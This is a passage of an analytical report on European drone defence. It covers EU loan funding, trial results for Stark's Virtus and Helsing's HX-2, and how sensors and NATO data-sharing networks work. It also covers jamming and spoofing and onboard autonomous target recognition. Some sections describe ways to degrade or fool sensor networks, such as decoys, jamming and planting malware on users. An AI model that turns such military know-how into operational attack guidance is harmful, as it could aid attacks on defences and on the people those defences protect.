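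Far more money is available through Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion long-term loan scheme that the EU adopted in May 2025. The first round ended in October 2026 with a €5.4 billion loan to Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026). The Commission opened a second round of €21.3 billion the next day and asked governments to prioritise air defence, drones, counter-drone systems and ammunition, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026). The Czech defence ministry has since submitted a non-binding application for more than €2.32 billion, according to Singsit's *Czech Republic seeks $2.53bn in EU SAFE loans for defence projects* (2026).

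The €150 billion comes as loans, which governments can spend on missiles or shells as well as drones. Euronews' *Streit um SAFE* (2026) reported in June that Eastern European governments had called for grants instead. They have a point, because loans leave the countries nearest to Russia paying for defences that also protect countries farther west.

The European Defence Fund has a budget of about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, which pays for research and development. It can help a company design a better drone, but an army has to use its own budget or a SAFE loan to buy drones in large numbers.

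### Stark's missed targets

In October 2025, four months before the Bundestag vote, Stark took four Virtus drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. It launched two, and both missed their targets "considerably", a source told Resilience Media (*At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*). Resilience Media heard that one drone's battery caught fire in mid-air, while the Financial Times reported that it caught fire on impact. During the exercise, temperatures reached 35 degrees and rain flooded the roads.

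A trial near Munster in northern Germany went no better. One Virtus missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). The Financial Times counted no legitimate hits in four attempts across the British and German trials, according to DroneXL (2026).

Stark responded that it relied on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Its managing director, Phil Lockwood, argued that companies had to make mistakes on training grounds or Europe would be unprepared to defend itself. Several competitors also defended Stark, though they had an interest in keeping armies patient with start-ups.

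The weather in Kenya is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two other German companies, Helsing and ARX Robotics, completed their demonstrations at the same exercise, as The Jerusalem Post reported. British soldiers operated Helsing's HX-2 there during 18 days of field testing without direct support from the company, according to a Helsing employee's account in Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*.

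By December, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent from the army's evaluations at its Altmark training centre, DroneXL reported. If Virtus had already had a 90 percent chance of hitting in October, and each attempt was independent, the probability of four misses in a row would have been $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. So either Stark improved the drone a great deal in two months or the later tests were much easier, and probably some of both happened.

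The next tests used live warheads against hard targets. Virtus passed them at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Each weapon had to hit its assigned target reliably and detonate properly. This is progress from October 2025, but the procurement office's statement gives no number of shots or hits and does not mention jamming, so the result is weak evidence of how often either drone would hit its target in a war.

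### Helsing's drones at the front

Helsing claimed that the HX-2 hit nearly 100 percent of its targets in October 2025 trials with German and British forces on European ranges, according to Espreso. In its first front-line tests, in Ukraine, it hit in only five of 14 cases, or 36 percent, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises a German newspaper's report on a Ukrainian document. The main causes of the failures were unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls, while Russian air defences contributed little.

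Fourteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 65 percent, so the weapon could be nearly useless or good. Even the upper end is well below the 100 percent that Helsing reported from test ranges.

Only a quarter of the HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to a November 2025 presentation that Espreso described, citing Bloomberg. Three sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. The drones also lacked some planned AI functions for navigation, target acquisition and terminal guidance. If a quarter launched and 36 percent of those hit, about one in eleven would have reached its target, but the two figures may come from different tests, and the 14 cases may already include failed launches.

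Helsing said it had not heard of the presentation, rejected the claim of a high failure rate at take-off and called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). The company also said that at least six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, according to BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). Kyiv Post reported that Germany's defence ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Bloomberg's sources nevertheless said that the setbacks had reduced demand and that Germany, which pays for the drones, would not order more until Ukraine showed interest.

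In March 2026 a reporter watched a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk prepare an HX-2 for a flight of several dozen kilometres (DW, *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The crew had chosen the day for its clear weather. On the first attempt the motor failed to start. On the second the drone took off, but clouds had gathered, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew abandoned the mission. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. An attacker could time an assault for bad weather, so a drone that needs clear skies would be poorly suited to guarding the Baltic border in November.

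Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting the drone to Russian electronic warfare. There is some reason for optimism, because the company's older HF-1 also began badly, according to the unit's senior sergeant. Helsing responded to complaints, and the HF-1 has since hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk. If the HX-2 improves as much, Germany may have been right to sign early.

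### How many hits an order would buy

The German armed forces seem to expect much less than 90 percent. They apparently count on an effective hit rate of at least 25 percent in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). Stark's poor results in the autumn look less damning on that assumption, because a drone with a 25 percent chance of hitting would miss four times in a row about 32 percent of the time.

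On the same assumption, Germany's first purchase looks small. If the ministry buys all 6,500 drones and a quarter of them hit, it would get about 1,600 hits. Hitting each of the 2,649 targets in Sawser's division-level battle once would take about 10,600 drones, though artillery, mines and FPV drones would deal with many of the nearer targets. Germany also intends to equip one brigade first, and because a brigade is much smaller than a division, the order is substantial for that unit but only a beginning for the whole eastern flank.

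### Is industry the main obstacle?

Rosenberg thinks the main obstacle is industrial. "We know what to build," he told Manea. Besides factory output, he counted small stocks, slow procurement and the distance between factories and the front as parts of the problem.

Ukraine's consumption supports him. Resilience Media put the front's need at around 100,000 drones a month. Russia launched 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones in the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). At that rate, Germany's 6,500 drones would last less than six days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Molniya is a simpler weapon and Russia is fighting along a very long front. But Stark's contract provides for several thousand drones over two years. If Stark delivered the first purchase of 2,200 over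 that period, it would supply about 92 a month.

The German programme supports Rosenberg less well, because qualification is holding back the series orders and a larger factory would not make a drone pass its tests sooner. Helsing's deliveries to Ukraine are a clearer counterexample. According to Espreso, the company had delivered about half of the 4,000 HF-1s in its 2024 deal, and roughly 40 percent of those were still in Ukraine's inventory. Ukraine badly needed weapons but had left about 800 of the drones unused. Demand for the HX-2 fell because of how the drone performed.

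Rosenberg could answer that slow testing is part of the procurement problem, and Germany has tried to fix it. The contracts let development, testing and training overlap, and the ministry legally classes the weapons as ammunition, so they need no certification as aircraft. Wiegold observes that still developing a product after the customer has it is usually a fault, but here it is planned. This overlap saves time if the defects are small, but if they are serious, soldiers will have trained on a weapon that the manufacturer has to redesign.

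Drones also go out of date, which makes it harder to separate the industrial problem from the technical one. Lancet and Molniya drones were long among Russia's most effective weapons near the front. Ukraine's General Staff says its forces stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 launched in that autumn week, almost 91 percent. Ukraine may have overcounted, but if the figure is roughly right, Russia had to launch eleven drones for each one that got through. A design that had worked well two years earlier had become a much worse purchase, however many Russia's factories could make.

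This is a reason for European governments not to fill warehouses with one model. The German contracts include clauses for continuous improvement, and new software can keep some stored drones useful. In a long war, a factory that can change its drone design within weeks may be more useful than a large stock. But it would help little against the fast opening attack that Rosenberg fears, because the defenders would have to fight the first days with what they already had. European governments therefore need both a modest stock that they renew and a production line that can expand. The US Army is studying workshops with 3D printers near the front. Rosenberg would also like some production there, but he acknowledged that it would be hard to protect.

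A third constraint is the supply of parts. Electric drones need motors with rare-earth magnets and batteries with lithium cells, and China dominates the production of both. It makes about nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rheinmetall says it produces the FV-014 entirely in the EU, but a European assembly line can still depend on Chinese materials. SAFE limits parts from outside the EU, its close European partners and Ukraine to 35 percent of component costs. This encourages the use of European suppliers, but magnets are such a small part of a drone's cost that a manufacturer could meet the limit and still have to stop work if China withheld them.

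Rosenberg's claim is therefore more convincing for simple drones, which Ukraine already makes in huge numbers, than for the longer-range weapons that Germany has chosen. Engineering and testing have been the first obstacle for those weapons. If the HX-2 and Virtus pass qualification, the next obstacle will be production, starting with Stark's ability to deliver several thousand drones in two years.

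## Sensor networks and the sharing of targeting data

A loitering munition such as Virtus can fly far beyond what its crew can observe, so somebody else has to find the target and send the crew a position that is still correct when the drone arrives. EFDI's planners want sensors in one country to supply these positions for weapons in another.

### What each sensor detects and misses

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, which gives an object's distance and direction. It works at night and through cloud, but the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects from it. The greatest distance $d$ at which a radar can detect something, in kilometres, is roughly

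$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. A radar on a 20-metre mast could detect an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 60. Hills and forests shorten the distance further. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres in 20 minutes.

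Putting the radar on an aircraft largely solves this problem. NATO sent AWACS radar aircraft to watch Polish airspace in late November 2026, according to Euronews' *NATO deploys AWACS airborne radar to monitor Polish airspace* (2026). But such aircraft are few and expensive, and they cannot stay in the air indefinitely. Radar crews also face clutter, which is unwanted echoes from trees, waves, birds and wind turbines. Software can filter out birds by discarding small, slow echoes, but this may also remove small drones.

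Microphones are cheap and send out no signal that an enemy could trace. They can pick up a petrol engine from a few kilometres away, sometimes from behind a hill that would block radar. Wind, rain and traffic drown out the sound, and small electric drones are quiet. Sound also takes almost 15 seconds to travel five kilometres, and in that time a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour moves more than 700 metres.

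Cameras are better than radar for identifying objects. A soldier can often tell a drone from a bird on video, which is hard to do from a radar echo. But a zoom lens covers only a narrow strip of sky, so another sensor usually has to show where to point it. Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so unlike daylight cameras they work at night, though fog and heavy rain weaken both.

A camera can also show what happened after a shot. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that at NATO FUSE, a demonstration in Latvia in October 2026, a thermal camera followed a target resembling Russia's Shahed attack drone after an interception. The target kept gliding and slowly lost height, so on radar alone it might have looked like a drone that was still attacking.

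Radio receivers detect the signals between a drone and its pilot, as well as enemy radars and jammers. They miss drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable and drones that fly a preset route in radio silence. NATO members keep much of this signal data in national systems. *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, proposes a network for sharing the data in near real time.

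Satellites can photograph assembly areas deep inside Russia. Cloud blocks their cameras, but some satellites carry radar that can form an image through it. Most pass over quickly, leaving a gap before the next one arrives. In a 90-minute gap, a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour could move 45 kilometres, more than the depth of the belts on Sawser's slides. More satellites shorten the gap. Eight allies plan to combine their national spacecraft in a constellation called HALO (Yaylali, 2026, *Eight NATO allies launch HALO satellite constellation initiative*). In November, NATO and the US Space Force launched a marketplace to speed up the purchase of commercial space data (NATO, 2026).

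No sensor on this list works well in all conditions, and Baltic winters are long, dark and cloudy. CSIS found that sensor malfunctions in harsh weather were among the problems that had slowed Ukraine's use of AI.

### From several reports to one track

Suppose an attack drone crosses into Latvia at a height of 100 metres on a clear night. Microphones pick up the sound of its engine and show roughly where it is. A radar then searches that area instead of the whole sky and supplies a more precise position. A thermal camera turns to that position, and a soldier identifies the object as a drone from the image.

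Fusion software combines these reports into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, course and identity. It predicts where the object should be when the next report arrives, compares the prediction with the report and adjusts the estimate, giving more weight to more accurate sensors. If the radar is typically wrong by 100 metres and the microphones by 300, the standard method gives the radar nine times the weight, and the combined error is about 95 metres. The microphones therefore barely improve the position estimate, but they are useful because they started the search and because an engine sound helps to rule out a bird.

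Matching reports to objects is often harder than averaging the reports. Software can turn two reports of one drone into two tracks, or merge two drones flying close together into a single track. Small timing errors are enough to cause this. If one country's clock is ten seconds slow, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour appears 500 metres from its true position, and a neighbour's software may add a second, nonexistent drone.

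### Why most alarms can be false

If a network observes 2,000 objects along a stretch of border in one day, most will be birds, farm vehicles, light aircraft and civilian drones. In this example, ten are hostile. The system catches 95 percent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 1,990 harmless ones. Even with these low error rates, it raises about 20 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so only about a third of its alarms are real.

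A second sensor can change this a great deal, depending on how the operators use it and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that all sensors have the same error rates.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hostile objects caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.5 | 19.9 | 32% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 9.0 | 0.2 | 98% |
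| Two sensors that share half their false alarms must agree | 9.0 | 10.0 | 48% |
| Either of two independent sensors is enough | 10.0 | 39.6 | 20% |

Two sensors are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. A radar and a camera are fairly close to independent, because a flock of birds that produces a confusing radar echo still looks like birds on video. Two thermal cameras on the same mast are not independent, because the same warm tractor may look like a troop carrier on both. Both also fail in fog, so the second camera adds little when the defenders most need it.

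When both sensors must agree, the system misses almost one hostile object in ten instead of one in twenty. A commander who fears a surprise attack might prefer to act on a detection by either sensor and accept 40 false alarms a day. Accepting that many is tolerable if an alarm only sends a reconnaissance drone to look, but it would be reckless if an alarm launched a weapon.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many of the objects are hostile. If 200 of the 2,000 were hostile, the same single sensor would raise about 208 alarms, of which 190 (91 percent) would be real. Alarms are therefore most trustworthy in a mass attack, when it is already clear that a war has begun, and much less trustworthy in the small, ambiguous attack that American analysts think Putin might try.

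On 27 November 2026, a drone briefly crossed Latvia's eastern border. Latvian forces detected it, issued a warning at 2:30 a.m. and launched an interceptor drone. The interceptor returned, but its flight did not establish where the drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026). Estonia sounded alerts in six counties the same morning, after the governor of Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region had reported a Ukrainian drone attack. A drone that strays over the Baltic states may therefore be Ukrainian, and a radar echo cannot show whether it is.

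### Ukraine's microphones and Delta

Ukraine's best-known acoustic network, Sky Fortress, consists of thousands of microphones on poles. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that each sensor cost about $400 to $500. The network sends a drone's route to mobile gun teams, who can wait ahead of the drone. Hecker said Ukraine had brought down 80 of the 84 drones in one recent attack.

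That result is impressive for such cheap equipment, but it comes from a single attack that Hecker chose as an example, and the microphones were only one part of the defence. The drones were also loud and slow, and they flew low. Russia later flew many of its Shaheds at 2,000 metres or more, where ground microphones have more trouble detecting them and machine guns cannot reach them. NATO should probably copy the network as one layer of defence among several.

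Zvook, another Ukrainian acoustic system, sends its detections to Delta, the shared battle map. CSIS reported that Ukraine's military increasingly requires all drones and reconnaissance systems to connect to such platforms, including those from foreign suppliers. The American company Skydio has linked its drones to Delta, and the maker of Griselda has linked its program, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. These sources have very different weaknesses, so Ukraine can still use intercepted phone calls when fog blocks a drone's camera.

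In late 2022 Ukrainian officials said that Delta helped them identify about 1,500 confirmed targets on a given day, and that hundreds of these were destroyed within 48 hours. The figures are old and come from the system's owners, but they suggest that many confirmed targets survived for two days or more. This was probably because Ukraine lacked the weapons to hit them, in which case better data would not have helped much.

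Delta also had an advantage that NATO lacks, because one government could order everyone to use it. *NATO Builds Classified Cloud to Fuse Ukraine's Battlefield Data* (Kohanets, 2025) reports that NATO had built a cloud service to store and process Ukraine's classified battlefield data, but that the parties still had to agree on rules for sharing before NATO could switch it on, which it expected to do in January 2026.

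### The data backbone

Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, thinks the alliance already has enough sensors to track many air threats. He said the problem is that their data sits in incompatible systems, and that NATO should move to sharing it through the cloud (Sherman, 2025, *NATO official*). *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, an Atlantic Council paper (Zuber and Herr, 2026), also attributes the main problem to something other than sensing capacity, namely gaps in fusing intelligence and responding to it. It says NATO designed the system for occasional crises rather than constant Russian probing.

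Goffus and the Atlantic Council paper are probably right about high-flying aircraft and missiles, which large military radars cover well. But the horizon limits each radar's view of low-flying drones to a few tens of kilometres, and sharing data cannot reveal a drone that no sensor has detected.

EFDI addresses the incompatible systems with the data backbone, which a team from the US Army in Europe developed over the first half of 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that participants compared the present arrangement to a telephone switchboard, where each pair of systems needs its own connection, and the new one to a radio channel that everyone can tune to. Connecting every pair among 100 systems takes 4,950 links, and adding one more system takes another 100. With a common channel, each system needs only one connection.

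The first coalition test was a "hackathon" in Wiesbaden from 15 to 18 June 2026. Engineers sent data from a Lithuanian radar to Finnish devices of the kind that platoon leaders would carry. Within days, six countries, including Finland, Lithuania and Italy, had joined the United States on the network. Captain Bennett Hellman, a machine learning engineer with the US Army, described it as a permanent network for testing and exercises. The test took place in an office, without live fire or jamming, but it did pass one country's sensor data to another country's soldiers, the step that Goffus had found missing.

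Gent, interviewed in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026), listed the steps that would follow if a microphone on the border picked up a drone. Somebody would first have to decide what to do with the raw sound, then process it into something useful and send the result to the neighbouring country, which would have to respond before the drone was gone.

The choice of where to keep raw data is partly political. Sending every recording to a central computer would overload the links and reveal much about national sensors. It is more practical for Latvia to process the sound in its own cloud and send Lithuania only a track with a time, position, course, likely identity and measure of confidence. American commanders say the data backbone could let allies share data freely while keeping control of their own operations (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army officials want unique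 ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*).

Both countries must then interpret the track in the same way, which requires common formats for time and position and a shared understanding of labels such as "unknown", "suspect" and "hostile". NATO's committees agree on such standards slowly, so the alliance is looking at AI that would translate between national command systems, as Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reported in November. Gent said that developers were also integrating large language models into the backbone. This is a good use for them as long as somebody checks the output, because mistranslating "suspect" as "hostile" would be dangerous and hard to spot from the translation alone.

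Finally, Lithuania has to choose an effector. If the drone is close and flying over fields, a gun or an interceptor drone may be enough. Over a town, the falling wreckage could do more harm than the drone, and a jammer might be safer. Software can rank the options by range, cost and remaining ammunition, but it needs an up-to-date list of what each unit has. The two governments must also have agreed on who may approve the shot.

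A project led by the French company Thales, with EU involvement, competes with the backbone. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test* that the project, one of several European efforts to share tactical data, has completed a live test with eight nations. Two common networks are better than thirty national ones, but they will still have to be connected to each other.

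### Whether the cross-border test took place

In May 2026, Gent told Janes that NATO planned its first cross-border sensor-to-shooter test by the end of the year. At least two member states in central and eastern Europe would share targeting data through the backbone, which was still "in design and development". ASDNews (2025) had published an example of such an exchange from the American arms maker Anduril, in which an Estonian radar detects an aircraft and instantly alerts air-defence batteries in Latvia.

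As of early December 2026, NATO does not appear to have announced that the test took place. The closest event was NATO FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects), held at the end of October as the finale of two weeks of trials at the Ādaži and Sēlija training areas in Latvia. Separate sets of trials tested networks, targeting and counter-drone weapons. Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale of NATO's transformation command described them as one chain to "sense, connect, understand, decide, and act", Cazalet reported. The demonstration showed how the alliance could defend its eastern border against threats including a swarm of drones, according to Shephard's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario*.

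FUSE included most of the elements of Gent's test. But both training areas are in Latvia, so engineers could have linked equipment from several countries there without sending a firing order across a border. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026) described the trials as NATO's largest new-technology experiment there so far. The network trials have taken place at Ādaži since 2022. The 2025 round drew more than 300 technical participants and included a drone flight between Estonia and Latvia, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. Flying a drone across a border is useful practice for air traffic control but much easier than getting countries to agree on a target.

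Unmanned Airspace reported that Captain Joe Pisoni of the US Navy, who directs the counter-drone trials, called technical compatibility only the starting point. He said the real test is whether the systems work together in the field and give operators information quickly enough. The evidence so far shows only technical compatibility. NATO has passed radar data between countries and run sensors and weapons together on a range, but it has not publicly shown a cross-border shot, let alone many in a row while an enemy interferes.

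### Maven, the Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD

NATO already has one large targeting platform. In March 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System from the American software company Palantir for the command that runs its military operations. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff assign weapons to them. It serves headquarters, while EFDI's backbone would also have to reach platoon leaders with tablets.

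The best public evidence for Maven is about how much labour it saves. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Donahue then commanded, had used it in exercises with a targeting staff of about 20. They compared this with a cell of more than 2,000 people that worked at a similar rate during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough because the 2003 staff worked in a real war with much older computers, but a hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss.

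Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the current figures are probably higher. But the drop in snow should worry anyone who plans to use such software in Estonia, and it would help if NATO published new accuracy figures from a Baltic winter.

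Britain wants its Digital Targeting Web to serve all its armed services. In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for it and set 2027 as the target date. ASGARD, the army's contribution, links reconnaissance drones, decision software and attack drones. Soldiers tried an early version in Estonia in May 2025, a few months after the army signed the first contracts. The army said ASGARD cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to minutes.

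Most of these projects depend on American technology. Chatham House, a London research institute, thinks that Europe cannot wholly detach its forces from American providers, and that building fully independent systems would be very expensive and could take decades. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) recommends treating data sharing as a core military capability from the moment of purchase. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, Jarnecki's paper for the defence institute RUSI, accepts that governments should use cloud technology, but lists dependence, transparency and geopolitical exposure among the concerns. Governments could reduce the exposure by insisting on the right to move their data to another supplier, and by keeping a basic system that runs without the cloud.

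### Measured and promised speed

The shortest time from detection to strike in EFDI's own literature is "as little as three to five minutes" along the eastern flank. The text that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance published gives no data for this figure. There has been no war on NATO's eastern flank in which to measure it, so it presumably comes from Ukraine, an exercise or an estimate. It also describes the best case, and planners need to know the typical time.

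ASGARD's "hours to minutes" is similarly imprecise, since it could describe a reduction from two hours to fifty minutes or from ten hours to two minutes. Maven's figures are useful, but they measure how many people the work takes rather than the delay before anyone acts on a target. The June hackathon showed that engineers could connect a radar and a foreign device within a week. That is fast for NATO, but it measures the time needed to set up a link rather than to use it.

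Faster data sharing also saves limited time, because it shortens only some of the steps in a strike. Suppose that confirming a target takes two minutes, sending the data to a neighbouring country takes four, and getting approval takes ten. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour then needs 24 minutes to reach a target 60 kilometres away, which brings the total to 40 minutes. If the backbone made the transfer instantaneous, the total would still be 36 minutes. A strike within five minutes requires almost immediate approval and a weapon that is very close or very fast, such as artillery.

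The time saved matters more in air defence. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 12 kilometres in those four minutes, which could determine whether it is intercepted over a forest or over a city.

### Jamming, hacking and false data

When jamming cuts a data link, the tracks already on a commander's screen stay there but go out of date. A vehicle that was moving at 30 kilometres an hour when the link failed could, after ten minutes, be anywhere within five kilometres of its last reported position, an area of almost 80 square kilometres. The software should show this growing uncertainty, because a commander who sees only a precise symbol on the map may order fire on a place the vehicle has already left.

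Engineers can send targeting data by several routes, including buried cables, radio relays and satellites. Cazalet reported that a hydrogen-filled airship monitored the ground and relayed data for the network at the October trials in Latvia, but an airship is a large, slow target. Each country should therefore be able to fight with its own sensors when the shared network fails, even if it does so less efficiently. Jamming of satellite navigation, which Zuber and Herr count among Russia's methods of constant pressure, can also corrupt a track even when the link works, because many sensors take their time and position from navigation satellites.

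Hacking could do more damage, because an intruder can steal more from a network that connects everyone. Someone inside the backbone might learn where the sensors and launchers are. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that attackers had sent Delta users messages about fake security certificates to plant malware. Such an attack can succeed by deceiving one user, without breaking the system's encryption. EFDI would connect eight countries and thousands of devices, so attackers would have many more users to target.

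False data is harder to notice than missing data. An inflatable tank with a heater inside can fool a daylight camera and a thermal camera together, deliberately exploiting the shared weakness from the false-alarm example. Cheap decoy drones can make a small raid look large. Such a mistake may waste one unit's ammunition in a single national system, but a shared picture spreads the mistake to every participating country at once.

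Sharing can also make one sensor's error look like agreement among several. Suppose a Lithuanian radar produces a false track. Latvia combines it with other data and passes it to Estonia, which sends it back to Lithuania as a new report. Two allies then appear to have confirmed the track, although every report came from the same radar. By the arithmetic in the table, a Lithuanian officer would think the alarm was about 98 percent likely to be genuine, when the probability was still only about 32 percent.

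The remedy is to attach a record of the original sensors to every track, so that software can recognise its own data when that data comes back. But this record would reveal which sensors each country has and how well they work, and some governments may prefer to keep that secret even from their allies.

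## Guidance and target recognition on board drones

A targeting network can give a crew the position of a Russian column, but the crew still has to get a drone there and hit the target. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions in Ukraine usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent. Jamming is one of the main causes of failure, which gives engineers a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack on their own.

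### What jamming does

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so that the receivers can no longer pick out the real signal. Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Spoofing replaces the navigation signal with a false one, which sends the drone to the wrong place.

According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, so a drone loses its link during its final approach. They also use larger equipment with powerful generators to disrupt a much wider area. Ukrainian drones bound for targets deep inside Russia must cross a strip of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide.

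Jamming also disrupts the side that does it. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time of the CSIS study, said that friendly jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI study that draws on fieldwork with Ukrainian units, found that soldiers often have to coordinate their jamming down to a single platoon, because a vehicle's jammer can cut off its own crew's radio. Some assault units jam hardest just before their troops advance, and rely more on unguided artillery while FPV drones are hard to use. In EFDI's uncrewed zone, the drones and jammers of several countries would share frequencies, so coordination would be harder than it is for Ukraine's single army.

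Some drone attacks fail without any enemy interference. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as a drone descends, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot steers towards a point behind it.

### Cable or software

A pilot who steers by fibre-optic cable instead of radio keeps a clear picture until impact, even when the drone drops behind a hill. But the cable can catch on a tree or break, and its length limits the range, commonly to between 10 and 20 kilometres. The spool also adds weight that could otherwise go to explosives. Each of these drones still needs a trained pilot, and Watling warns that the enemy can still find and strike pilots who use cables.

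The alternative is software on the drone that keeps guiding it when the radio link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module for FPV drones costs around $50 to $100. Software weighs little, doesn't limit the range and makes the drone easier to fly. But it will steer the drone into whatever it has locked on to, and nobody can correct a mistake once the link has failed.

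Cable is probably the better choice for a trained pilot attacking a target a few kilometres away, because it keeps a person in control to the end. Software is the only practical choice at 100 kilometres, and it suits an army short of pilots. Neither helps much in fog, because the pilot and the software both need a clear camera view of the target.

### Navigation, recognition and terminal guidance

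Drone software can do three separate jobs, and on many drones it does only one or two of them, but companies sell all of it as "AI".

A drone navigating without satellite positioning compares its camera images with stored satellite and terrain images. Between matches, it estimates how far it has flown from how the ground moves through the picture. Small errors in this estimate add up, so a drone that misjudges distance by 2 percent is a kilometre off after 50 kilometres unless it finds a landmark to correct its position. Snow, open water and unbroken forest offer few landmarks.

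Shield AI, an American company, told CSIS that its V-BAT reconnaissance drone passed a test against seven powerful jammers in 2024. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rocket artillery struck.

A person chooses the route and destination before launch. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan that covered the mission minute by minute. The routes of such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. In 2025 a person also flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach.

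CSIS found that the range of target recognition software had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 11 seconds to cover 300 metres and 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. The longer range gives a person time to check what the software has found, and lets the drone lock on before it comes within reach of a small jammer.

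Usually, the software marks an object on the screen and the pilot decides whether to attack it. Some newer Ukrainian drones can distinguish dozens of categories of military objects, and the operator sets the parameters before launch, according to Internetua's *ШІ змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. An operator who only sets parameters approves a class of objects before the drone has found any, instead of judging a particular vehicle on a screen.

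In terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target, one algorithm tracks it from frame to frame, and another steers the drone towards it. Soldiers call a common form of this "pixel lock". The simplest versions track a patch of the image without recognising what it shows, so the lock can slip from a truck to a bush beside it. While the link lasts, the pilot can adjust the drone's course to hit a weaker part of the vehicle. Once the link is lost, the drone continues without human input.

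The Fourth Law treats terminal guidance as the first of five steps. When the plan is complete, a pilot would launch a drone and mark a place on a map, and the drone would find a target there, bomb it and return in radio silence.

### Why CSIS and RUSI seem to disagree

CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation, which here includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. This is the best-known figure for what the software achieves.

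The figure is an estimate, not a trial result. Several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed it was correct. Some of them sell the software and so had a reason to exaggerate, although the soldiers had less. CSIS sums up the gain as three to four times, but its own ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight times, so the numbers are rough. The standard of success is also generous. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", which means it probably hits the tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point.

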